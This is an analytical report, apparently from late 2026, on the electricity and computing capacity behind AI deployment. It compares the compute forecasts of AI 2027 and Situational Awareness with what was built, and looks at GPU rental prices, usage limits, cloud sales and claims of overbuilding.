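Token prices have also become a poorer guide to electricity use. Anthropic cut the list price of its Opus models by two-thirds in November 2025, yet its margins rose because its costs fell faster. *Ways to think about token pricing*, an essay from July 2026, attributes current prices to a shortage of computing capacity and calls them unstable. During a shortage, a company can raise prices without using more power per token, and prices may fall when the shortage ends even if efficiency hasn't improved.

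The 2026 evidence on cost per task is mixed. On one side, SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that buyers should compare models by cost per task instead of cost per token. Anthropic's Mythos model costs five times as much per token as Opus, but SemiAnalysis says it solves the same problems with fewer tokens, which offsets much of the difference.

The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that Opus 4.7 broke the same text into more tokens than Opus 4.6. A developer measured an average increase of 32.5% on real coding material, and users who compared 483 requests found a 37% increase. The price per token did not change, so each request cost more.

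The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because a user who pays 37% more per request would still save money if the new model finished the job in half as many requests. A forecast would need the total cost of a large set of accepted results before and after a change of model, and neither source gives it. When a new model divides text into tokens differently, tokens per workday also can't be safely compared across models without an adjustment.

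Longer tasks, by contrast, increase power use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) studied eight leading models on a standard set of software problems and found that agents used far more tokens than a model that answers a coding question in one go or in a conversation. As companies hand over whole projects, the agent's context grows, so it reads more text at each step. If a project has ten times as many steps and the average context is five times as long, the agent reads 50 times as many tokens, though with caching most of them take little computation.

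*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* predicts that until about 2028, companies will use all their efficiency gains to make agents more reliable, so the cost of an AI employee will stay the same. After that, it predicts that smaller models will become good enough for most work and costs will fall quickly. The timing is a guess, but the argument is reasonable, because a company whose agent fails a third of the time will often prefer a more reliable agent to a cheaper one.

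### Rebound in demand

People also use more AI as it becomes more efficient. Skeptical Science points out that large gains in chip efficiency have not reduced AI's total electricity use. This is an example of the Jevons paradox, in which making a technology more efficient increases the total amount of a resource it uses. On 2020 hardware, Hausfather's eight weeks of work would have needed about 950 kWh instead of 170 kWh, but he would probably have done much less of it.

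The effect of greater efficiency on electricity consumption depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency doubles and the price of AI work halves. If each 1% fall in price raises use by about 0.7%, use will grow by 62% and electricity consumption will fall by 19%. If each 1% fall raises use by about 1.2%, use will more than double and electricity consumption will grow by 15%.

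Kim and colleagues included this kind of response in a model of the American economy and energy system. They calculated electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing by the energy per calculation. In their baseline, which holds efficiency fixed, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Changing the response to price altered electricity use by no more than 5%, while a stronger response to rising incomes increased it by about 150% by mid-century.

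Those results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how demand responds to price, which they based partly on studies of internet services. Nobody has yet measured how businesses' demand for AI labour responds to its price. That demand could respond much more strongly than demand for internet access, because AI that costs less than a worker can take over tasks that companies now pay people to do.

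Rebound does not change the power needed for a fixed amount of work, such as the 350 million case, so it should not be added to the power per worker-equivalent. But it makes such a deployment more likely and increases demand from other uses, such as video generation, that would compete for the same chips.

### How the figure could change by 2030

The table shows how starting values of 0.12 GW and 0.58 GW per million worker-equivalents would change over four years under different assumptions. In the stronger efficiency case, chip efficiency doubles every two years, and software and models cut the energy per token by another factor of four. The cases with harder work assume that an average workday takes ten times as many tokens, with the same mix of cached input, new input and output.

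| Change by 2030 | Starting from 0.12 GW | Starting from 0.58 GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 GW | 0.58 GW |
| Chips improve 1.3 times a year | 0.04 GW | 0.20 GW |
| Stronger efficiency gains | 0.01 GW | 0.04 GW |
| Ten times the tokens, no efficiency gains | 1.2 GW | 5.8 GW |
| Ten times the tokens, chips improve 1.3 times a year | 0.42 GW | 2.0 GW |
| Ten times the tokens, stronger efficiency gains | 0.08 GW | 0.36 GW |

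The extreme results are the least likely. Efficiency will almost certainly improve somewhat, so 5.8 GW is hard to believe. The 0.01 GW result would require broad office work to take no more tokens than the tasks AI does best today. If efficiency gains roughly offset the extra tokens that harder work takes, the power per worker-equivalent in 2030 will be about the same as now.

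## What do scenarios of rapid AI progress assume about computing power?

The best-known scenarios of rapid AI progress assumed roughly as much computing capacity for 2025 and 2026 as companies later built. For 2030 they assume over 400 GW of AI capacity worldwide, more than twice the 180 GW in the middle case above. AI could still have large effects before 2030, because a single company might automate AI research with about 10 GW. The size of the buildout is weak evidence of when transformative AI will arrive, since chip supply and lenders also limit what companies can buy.

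### What the authors assumed

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the chips and power behind the scenario. Dean expected chips to do 1.35 times as much computing per unit of area each year, and manufacturers to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these rates give growth of about 2.2 times a year.

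| End of year | World AI computing (H100-equivalents) | AI data-centre power | Spending that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 9 GW | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 15 GW | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 29 GW | $600 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | 62 GW | $1 trillion |

About 50 GW of the 2027 total would be in the United States. Dean also expected the leading company's share of the world's AI computing to rise from about 5% in 2024 to as much as 20%, which would give it about 10 GW by December 2027.

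Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier and bolder forecast in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He assumes that the computing power of the largest training cluster keeps growing about threefold a year and that total investment in AI doubles each year. He gives the power needed for all AI as a share of American electricity production, which is about 4,250 TWh a year. The last column converts that share into an average draw.

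| Year (approximate) | Largest training cluster | Investment in AI | Average power for all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1 GW | $150 billion | 5–10 GW |
| 2026 | 1 GW | $500 billion | 24 GW |
| 2028 | 10 GW | $2 trillion | 97 GW |
| 2030 | 100 GW | $8 trillion | 485 GW |

Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AI to match people. The trillion-dollar 2030 cluster would be for superintelligence, or for human-level AI if that proved harder to reach than expected.

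In 2025 Anthropic said that the United States would need 50 GW of AI capacity by 2028. Dean gives the same total for the end of 2027, up to a year earlier. Anthropic was describing a need rather than forecasting, and it benefits if governments make it easier to build AI capacity.

### How the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

| Forecast | Assumed | Estimate of what companies built |
|---|---|---|
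| Dean, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Dean, end of 2025 | 15 GW | 18–24 GW running |
| Dean, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | Very roughly 27–42 million by late November |
| Dean, end of 2026 | 29 GW | About 44 GW by late November |
| Situational Awareness, 2026 | Largest cluster of 1 GW | At least two sites above 1 GW |
| Situational Awareness, 2026 | 24 GW average for all AI | 26–35 GW at a load of 60–80% |

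The 27–42 million figure is only a rough check because it applies the computing per megawatt at New Carlisle and Abilene to the world's estimated IT power. The sales figure for the end of 2025 has also risen since Epoch AI's first count of just over 15 million H100-equivalents, which was published on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

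Dean's estimate of computing was close, but his estimate of electrical power was too low because he allowed 1 kW of data-centre power for each H100, whereas the estimates above use about 1.75 kW. His figure of 62 GW for the end of 2027 is probably too low for the same reason. Adding the 30–50 GW that new chips may need in 2027 to today's 44 GW gives 74–94 GW.

His forecast for the leading company has held up well too. He estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and growth of 3.4 times a year would have taken it to 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would require growth of 2.5 times a year, which is slower than OpenAI's recent pace.

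Aschenbrenner's 1 GW cluster also appeared on schedule. Abilene, with about a million H100-equivalents on roughly 1 GW, matches his 2026 figures almost exactly. But a site of that size is not necessarily a training cluster, since its owner may use much of it for inference or smaller experiments. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The graders are very unsure of this because companies disclose little about training.

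Anthropic's 50 GW looks achievable. On the estimates above, the United States has about 22 GW now and will add about 51 GW for AI by the end of 2028. Even if developers finished only 60% of the new capacity, the total would pass 50 GW.

### What they assume for later years

The forecasts rise above likely supply after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, reports that the AI Futures Project expected 435 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Its own estimate is about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Both figures are well above the high case of 260 GW for the end of 2030.

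Europe 2031 bases its lower figure on a shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. It assumes there will be about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips for 780–870 GW of data centres between 2026 and 2031. Adding 340 GW would therefore take 39–44% of their theoretical output, and phones, computers and other products also need advanced chips. Memory production and chip packaging would have to grow to match.

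The gap is wider for individual sites. Epoch AI expects the largest sites of early 2028 to reach about 1.7–2.3 GW, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. Companies can spread one training run over several sites, and Dean expects them to try using two or three. For 2030, Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will draw 4–16 GW, compared with Aschenbrenner's 100 GW.

Aschenbrenner argued that natural gas could power even the 100 GW cluster. He estimated that 40 rigs could drill the required 1,200 or so wells in less than a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build. The gas may well be available, but two years now looks too short for the plants, since the largest turbine manufacturer is selling production slots for 2030 and later.

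He also defended the spending as large but not unprecedented. British railway companies invested a total of about 40% of the country's GDP between 1841 and 1850. Still, his figure of $8 trillion for 2030 is about five times the yearly cost of the middle case above.

### How automation could pay for more chips

Spending on that scale would be easier to finance if AI were already increasing the world's output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of that process. It works as a loop:

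1. Society invests in chips, factories and data centres, and in research on better hardware and software. Together these increase "effective compute", which counts both the amount of computing and how well the software uses it.
2. Effective compute used for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do. Effective compute used for inference increases the number of digital workers doing them.
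3. Automated work increases the economy's output.
4. Society invests part of the additional output in more computing and research, and the loop starts again.

The speed of the loop depends on values the user chooses, including the amount of computing needed to automate everything and the cost of expanding quickly. *GATE* is therefore a way to explore assumptions and does not make a single forecast. It also leaves out the supply of training data and treats the tasks in the economy as a fixed list, although automation usually creates new ones.

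Its basic version assumes a single planner who knows exactly how AI will develop and invests for everyone's benefit. Real investors don't know how much computing automation will take, so an optional part of the model lets them learn from results as they go. The modellers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment. Another option accounts for companies keeping only part of the benefit of the research they pay for, which also reduces investment. Companies could therefore spend much less than the planner would, even if AI were about to automate most work.

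### Research first or the whole economy?

In *AI 2027*, AI works on AI research before it does most other jobs. Dean expects the leading company to run 300,000 copies of its model in early 2027, each generating 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies by the end of the year, each generating 430. He assumes people think at about 10 words a second, so each copy would think 17 times as fast as a person at first and 32 times as fast later. The copies would be equivalent to about 5 million people in early 2027 and 19 million by December, without adjusting for the nights and weekends people take off. The smallest deployment case, 10 million worker-equivalents, is between these two figures.

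The copies themselves would need little power. The table divides Dean's figure of 10 GW for the leading company according to his breakdown of its computing in late 2027.

| Use | Share | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 6% | 0.6 GW |
| Research experiments | 35% | 3.5 GW |
| Generating training data | 22% | 2.2 GW |
| Training | 20% | 2.0 GW |
| Serving customers | 13% | 1.3 GW |
| Monitoring AI systems | 4% | 0.4 GW |

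If doing the work of 19 million people takes 0.6 GW, a million worker-equivalents would need 0.03 GW, near the bottom of the range in the previous section. But automated researchers also need to test their ideas, and experiments, data and training would take another 7.7 GW. Dean keeps the researchers' share at 6% because adding more of them would leave too little computing for their experiments. A power estimate for automated AI research should therefore include the whole programme, which is about 8 GW on his figures. He calls this breakdown a best guess, and the total could be 50% higher because he allows too little power per chip.

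Even so, one company could have that much capacity in 2027 or 2028. It could start quickly, because it already controls the chips and doesn't need to persuade customers to reorganise their work. An economy-wide deployment would need hundreds of millions of worker-equivalents, spread across companies with their own security rules, old software and legal checks. At 0.12 GW per million worker-equivalents, the 350 million case would draw 42 GW on average, and none of that power could go to idle chips or research.

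Automated research could then reduce the power needed for the wider deployment. Dean expects the best model to shrink during 2027 from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If power per token fell in proportion, the 350 million case would need about 8 GW instead of 42 GW. This is one of the most speculative parts of the scenario because it assumes that AI researchers make very fast progress.

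Hardware would improve much more slowly. Even with AI helping to design chips, Dean expects the average chip made in 2027 to do 2.4 times as much computing per unit of area as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the normal trend. New designs still have to be made in the same factories, and data centres still need turbines and grid connections.

A company that puts research first may also delay wider deployment. Dean expects the share of computing that serves customers to fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% in late 2027, partly because the company delays releasing its best models. Customers would still have about 2 million H100-equivalents, over 25 times as many as in 2024.

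### Do purchases reveal what companies believe?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work people do. In February 2026 he put the chance of this within ten years at 90%, and gave roughly even odds that it would take one to three years. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic was not buying far more computing capacity.

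Patel argues that the world pays people about $50 trillion a year in wages, so a company that expected to replace even part of that work within three years should want something like $10 trillion of computing by 2029. No company had ordered anything close to that, which suggested to him that they thought such AI was perhaps ten years away.

Amodei first replied that $10 trillion of computing starting in mid-2027 "can't be produced". He is clearly right about that date. Over a five-year contract, $10 trillion is $2 trillion a year, enough to rent 130–200 GW at his figure of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year. That is three to five times all the AI capacity running today.

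His second reply was that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to commit to paying for computing power before it knows whether the revenue will come. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026, and two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. If the company committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

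The revenue could also arrive well after the technology. Amodei thought the delay would be one or two years but could be as long as five, since large companies need time to approve new software and medical discoveries need trials. Patel objected that a company with a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could have the geniuses do AI research or start businesses. Amodei accepted that more computing would help, but doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on it would speed up research much more than spending $300 billion.

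Amodei also argued that the industry as a whole was already building what Patel described. He estimated that it would build 10–15 GW in 2026 and triple that each year, reaching perhaps 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. This part of his reply is weaker. The industry probably added 20–26 GW in eleven months, more than he estimated for all of 2026, but the 300 GW built in 2029 alone would exceed the high case's total at the end of 2030. His expectation of trillions of dollars a year in computing by 2028 or 2029 depends on supply growing much faster than it probably can.

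### The decision in numbers

Suppose a laboratory must order capacity two years before it opens, at $12 billion per gigawatt per year. Each gigawatt it can fill brings in $18 billion a year, or 1.5 times the cost. That ratio comes from a simplified example Amodei gave, in which half of the computing serves customers. If powerful AI arrives on time, demand is enough to fill 50 GW. If it arrives a year late, first-year demand fills only 8 GW and brings in $144 billion. The laboratory can cover losses of up to $150 billion.

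| Order | Cost in first year | Profit if AI is on time | Profit or loss if AI is a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | $120 billion | $60 billion | $24 billion |
| 24 GW | $288 billion | $144 billion | −$144 billion |
| 50 GW | $600 billion | $300 billion | −$456 billion (bankruptcy) |

Suppose also that bankruptcy would cost the owners the $150 billion and another $1 trillion in profits they expected later. The best order then depends on how confident they are that AI will arrive on time:

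- Below 67%, ordering 10 GW has the highest expected profit.
- Between 67% and 87%, the best order is 24 GW.
- Above 87%, it is 50 GW.

Owners who are 70% confident and owners who are 85% confident would both order 24 GW, because that is about the most they could order and still survive being wrong. An outsider could therefore infer more about their reserves than about their beliefs from the size of the order. At even odds, which is close to Amodei's own estimate for the next few years, the smallest order is best. His 90% confidence for the next ten years hardly affects the choice, because a contract that starts in 2027 requires revenue in 2027.

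A company that orders cautiously may also end up with too little computing power. In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of more than tenfold a year, and the company rented capacity from SpaceXAI, a competitor. Renting can sometimes fill the gap, provided that another company has ordered too much.

### How much the buildout reveals about dates

When suppliers can't meet demand, the quantity sold is weak evidence of what buyers expect. Nvidia expects supply to limit its growth in 2027. If it does, the company will sell the same number of chips that year whether its customers expect transformative AI in 2028 or in 2035.

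Supply limits are a weaker defence for capacity due in several years, because buyers can pay manufacturers to expand. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The three largest turbine manufacturers expected about $100 billion in revenue over five years from roughly 100 GW of turbines, and were investing around $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If technology companies had offered double, the extra $100 billion would have covered 20 years of that investment.

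A company that was sure in 2024 it would need hundreds of gigawatts by 2028 had good reason to make such an offer. Today's turbine shortage suggests that either few companies were that sure or their lenders were not. Large advance payments for equipment due for delivery in 2029–2031 would therefore be better evidence of what companies now expect than the number of chips they buy for 2027.

Lenders, landlords and cloud companies also decide how much gets built, and they mainly care whether customers will pay. They could finance a very large buildout because they expect AI to be profitable software, even if they don't expect it to replace most workers. They could also refuse to finance one even if an AI lab had good private evidence that transformative AI was close.

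*AI 2027* provides a direct test of how closely AI progress follows computing. The AI Futures Project found that computing grew mostly on schedule in 2025, but that overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was only about 65% as fast as predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and one of the graders later put it further ahead in a comment on Second Thoughts. AI sped up software research much less than the scenario had assumed. At 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training computing and staff moves that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The graders say that most of their uncertainty about dates concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing, which cannot be determined by counting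 data centres.

Someone who gives transformative AI by 2030 a 20% chance might think a data-centre buildout at least as large as today's would be 90% likely if such AI were coming by then and 60% likely if it were not. The 60% reflects the possibility that ordinary commercial demand could also justify the buildout. Seeing today's buildout should then raise their estimate to 27%. If orders had collapsed instead, their estimate should have fallen to 6% under the same assumptions, though a financial crisis could cause a collapse without changing what AI can do.

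## Is today's capacity fully used?

In early December 2026, customers had probably booked nearly all the AI capacity that was running, though much of what they booked was poorly used. The market was looser than in the spring, and rents for small clusters of new chips fell in November. Nobody publishes a worldwide figure for how much capacity is in use, so analysts rely on indirect signs.

| Sign | Recent evidence from 2026 | What it can't show |
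|---|---|---|
| Rents for older chips | H100 rents rose 35% from January to October | Whether renters keep the chips busy |
| Usage limits | Anthropic raised its limits in May after renting 0.3 GW | Whether other companies are short too |
| Cloud companies' statements | In April, Microsoft expected shortages to last through 2026 | How much more customers would buy |
| Vacancy and advance bookings | By April, customers had booked all chips due before about August | Whether tenants need what they booked |
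| Tokens compared with chips | Token use rose 50% from July to the autumn | How much computing each token takes |

### Rents for older chips

A chip normally gets cheaper to rent as better ones appear. If its rent rises instead, customers probably can't get enough of the newer chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The table shows the middle half of prices for one-year contracts.

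| Period | Price per chip-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

GPU rents rose by about 41% in six months. H100s rented by the hour without a contract were sold out from February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and that others sublet parts of their clusters.

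Dylan Patel argued in early 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years before because of what it could now produce. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and needs less computing per token, so the same H100 can generate more tokens, and each is worth more to customers. The April midpoint for H100 rents, however, was still 21% below the 2023 midpoint.

Patel also estimated that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, an H100 would rent for about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Actual rents in April were more than twice as high, which is good evidence that newer chips were scarce.

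Prices kept rising until the autumn. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that between January and October rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices by 17–21% on 1 October.

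Rents can rise because supply is limited, even if demand hasn't grown. Early in 2026, server manufacturers raised prices by more than their own costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis says this led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters. Published rents cover only part of the market, because AI laboratories rent most of their capacity on private contracts of four or five years. SemiAnalysis also arranges some rentals, so it isn't a neutral observer.

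### The price cuts of November 2026

In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that article, gives some of its figures. An executive at a company that runs AI models said rents on some multi-year contracts had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. Another company leased two types of Blackwell chip for up to 20% less than the October average. Hourly B200 rents fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

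SpaceX also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic had reportedly decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for around $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. Only five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that every large cloud company was pressing SpaceX for more capacity, according to Waters (2026) in *The Pump Before the Dump*.

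These cuts are only limited evidence of slack. If H200s need about as much power as H100s, the 50,000 chips need roughly 70 MW of IT power, about 0.2% of the world total estimated earlier. Anthropic may also be replacing those chips with newer ones. B200 rents more than doubled between January and October, so they were still about twice the January level after falling 8.8%.

Rental prices were also moving in different directions. In the week to 28 November, the price of the B200 rose by 4.7% and that of the more powerful B300 fell by 5.7%, while H100 and H200 prices both rose, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, an Italian report from early December, says that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10% in November. It also quotes Musk as saying that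 prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-connected clusters. This difference would explain the mixed evidence, though Musk is trying to rent out large clusters himself.

### Usage limits and the Colossus 1 lease

AI companies can ration capacity by limiting how much each customer uses. By spring 2026 Anthropic had tightly limited developers' usage and begun charging more of them based on how much they used, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). In May Anthropic rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists the site's capacity as more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, all available within a month.

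As soon as Anthropic found more capacity, it doubled the five-hour limits on its coding agent for most paid plans, ended the lower limits that had applied to some subscribers at busy times, and let software companies send more requests to its Opus models. The timing is strong evidence that Anthropic had been short of capacity.

Colossus 1 contains a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that the lease could bring in $3–4 billion a year. That is $10–13 billion per gigawatt a year, the usual price for AI capacity, even though many of the chips were old.

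The shortage was partly specific to Anthropic. Patel says Anthropic ordered cautiously and then had to turn to suppliers it would previously have avoided. SpaceXAI could spare an entire site. A company can also set usage limits to stop heavy users costing more than they pay, whether or not it has spare chips, so the limits at busy times are better evidence of a shortage than limits that apply all day.

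### Cloud companies' sales

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in April that demand still exceeded capacity, and the company expected this to last through 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Sellers have a reason to say so, but sales can be used to test the claim, since revenue should rise soon after capacity opens if customers are waiting for it. Hood said that sales at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had beaten expectations because some capacity was ready earlier in the quarter than planned.

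In July, Microsoft said that customers were using new AI capacity almost immediately (Hindustan Times, *Microsoft's $41B AI spending drives Azure growth and beats expectations*). Azure's growth then rose to 48% in the quarter to September, and Microsoft expected 49–50% in the next quarter (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*). This is some of the best evidence that today's capacity is fully used, though the Azure and Google Cloud figures include ordinary cloud services.

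Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports that the value of Microsoft's new contracts fell by 12% from a year earlier, and that its contracted backlog stayed at about $677 billion. Demand may be slowing, or Microsoft may have little capacity left to sell. A few very large contracts can also swing these figures from one quarter to the next.

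### Vacancy and advance bookings

A vacancy rate is the share of finished data-centre space that has no tenant. A low rate shows that developers have not built more than tenants will lease, but a tenant pays rent whether or not its computers are busy. Tenants often sign leases before a building opens, so the building is never counted as vacant. Vacancy rates usually leave out buildings that cloud companies own and use themselves.

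Advance bookings of chips are a more direct sign. According to SemiAnalysis, by April 2026 customers had booked all the rental capacity due to open before August or September. But bookings can include hoarding. SemiAnalysis also found that customers renting chips by the hour were refusing to give them up because they feared they would not get them back.

Some companies may now be trying to sell the capacity they hoarded. NOWnews reported that 59% of participants at a trading event for chip contracts wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already leased, which a vacancy rate would not count as vacant. The share of sellers may have been higher at the event than in the market as a whole, so these percentages are a weak measure of the surplus.

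### Tokens compared with chips

Token use has grown far faster than the supply of chips. According to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, Google processed 330 times as many tokens, including free and internal use, in May 2026 as in May 2024. The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would have grown only ninefold over the same two years.

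Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, show a similar rise. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 125-fold from January 2025. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that token use by agents grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026.

This growth doesn't prove that chips are fully used, because token counts could rise quickly even while chips became less busy. Better software and caching let each chip process many more tokens, and OpenRouter's customers have moved towards open models, which are often smaller.

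Spending on tokens would be more informative. Tunguz reports in *How Large is the AI Circle?* that token use grew by 50% between July and the autumn, while prices fell by 41%. If both figures describe the same market, spending fell by about 12%. Customers had been switching to smaller, cheaper models, so part of the fall in price reflects a change in what they bought.

### How booked capacity can be poorly used

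"Fully used" can mean that someone has rented the chips, that the chips are running a job, or that they are calculating as fast as they can. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips. Customers rent 950 of them, and at a typical moment 600 are running jobs at 20% of their maximum speed. The chips are then 95% rented and 60% busy, but do only 12% of the calculations they theoretically could.

Figures like 20% are normal for inference. In its 2025 estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips would achieve 5–30% of their theoretical maximum. A chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each new token, and its calculating circuits are idle much of that time. The connection to memory may already be full, so the unused 70–95% is not spare capacity that a company could sell immediately.

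Companies can recover some unused capacity by batching more requests together, though each customer may wait longer. Microsoft said in April that it had increased the inference output of its most-used Copilot models by 40% through changes to software and hardware. Gains like this add capacity without a new building or power connection.

A company also needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some will be idle at night. SpaceX's accounts suggest that the gap between booked and productive capacity can be large. Tunguz calculates that SpaceX earned $2.44 per chip-hour in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a contract price of $5.27. Idle chips may explain part of the difference, as may newly installed chips and those SpaceX used for its own models.

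The gap between chips sold and chips running at the end of 2025 could just mean that chips were waiting for a powered building or that installation took a few months. It would be evidence of weak demand only if owners had somewhere to install the chips and still couldn't find customers, so the unsold servers reported in November matter more.

### Subsidies and circular purchases

Demand depends on price, and AI companies sometimes charge less than their services cost to provide. Suppose a $200 subscription lets a developer use $600 worth of computing. If the developer would use only half as much at full price, the subsidy accounts for half of that demand. Charging by usage, as Anthropic increasingly does, reduces this effect.

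Suppliers can also create demand for their own products. If a chip manufacturer promises to rent any computing capacity a cloud company cannot sell, a bank may lend the cloud company money to buy more of the manufacturer's chips. All of the new capacity then has a customer, even if nobody else wants it.

Nvidia makes commitments of this kind to specialist AI cloud companies. According to Waters, who is openly pessimistic about the industry, Nvidia cut these commitments from $36 billion to $32 billion in November. They now apply only if the companies can finance the equipment. At $10–13 billion per gigawatt per year, $32 billion would rent 2.5–3.2 GW for one year, or about 0.5–0.6 GW for five. Even 3.2 GW is only about 7% of the AI capacity now running, so these commitments alone can't explain the shortage. Nvidia's other guarantees and leases could add to the effect.

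Payments from ordinary customers are better evidence of real demand. Tunguz estimates that companies will pay roughly $130 billion to run AI models in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025. Some of that comes from start-ups spending investors' money, but Anthropic's revenue alone reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

### Slow adoption by ordinary firms

Most workers still use little paid AI. In April, Microsoft had just over 20 million paid users of Copilot, its assistant for office work, or about 0.6% of the number of employed people worldwide. The number of new paid users was growing quickly, and many people use other products. In a survey of 455 senior technical staff reported by Tunguz, 43% named security and governance as the most important problem, which may be why large firms are moving slowly.

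Data centres can be full even if adoption is slow, because a few heavy users can fill them. The top 1% of companies by AI spending paid $7,205 per employee in August, according to Tunguz, though this was 9.7% less than in July. Demand that depends on so few customers could fall quickly if they cut their budgets.

Customers' profits are a lagging indicator of how much AI capacity is in use. A firm pays for tokens before it knows whether they will save it money, so AI could have no effect on most firms' profits even while every chip was in use. If the savings never came, those firms would eventually spend less. Suppliers are already under financial strain. Martin reports that Alphabet's profit fell by 25% in the third quarter and that both Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than they brought in. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the same quarter, so Alphabet's strain came more from the cost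 of the buildout than from a lack of customers.

### The overbuilding argument

Some analysts expect companies to build far more data-centre capacity than they need. *The Gigawatt Bubble* (2025), by Strategy&, part of the consulting group PwC, estimates that 50–60 GW could be stranded by 2030. Each idle gigawatt would put at risk up to $12 billion of data-centre investment and $2 billion of power infrastructure. The report says demand may be lower than expected because of more efficient chips and models, a shortage of training data, and tighter regulation.

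The 50–60 GW is the difference between a high forecast of supply and a medium forecast of demand. That much capacity would be idle if developers built for a boom that didn't come and didn't cut their plans as the surplus grew. A shortage of training data might slow the development of better models, but companies could still use existing ones for much more work. Regulation could reduce supply as well as demand.

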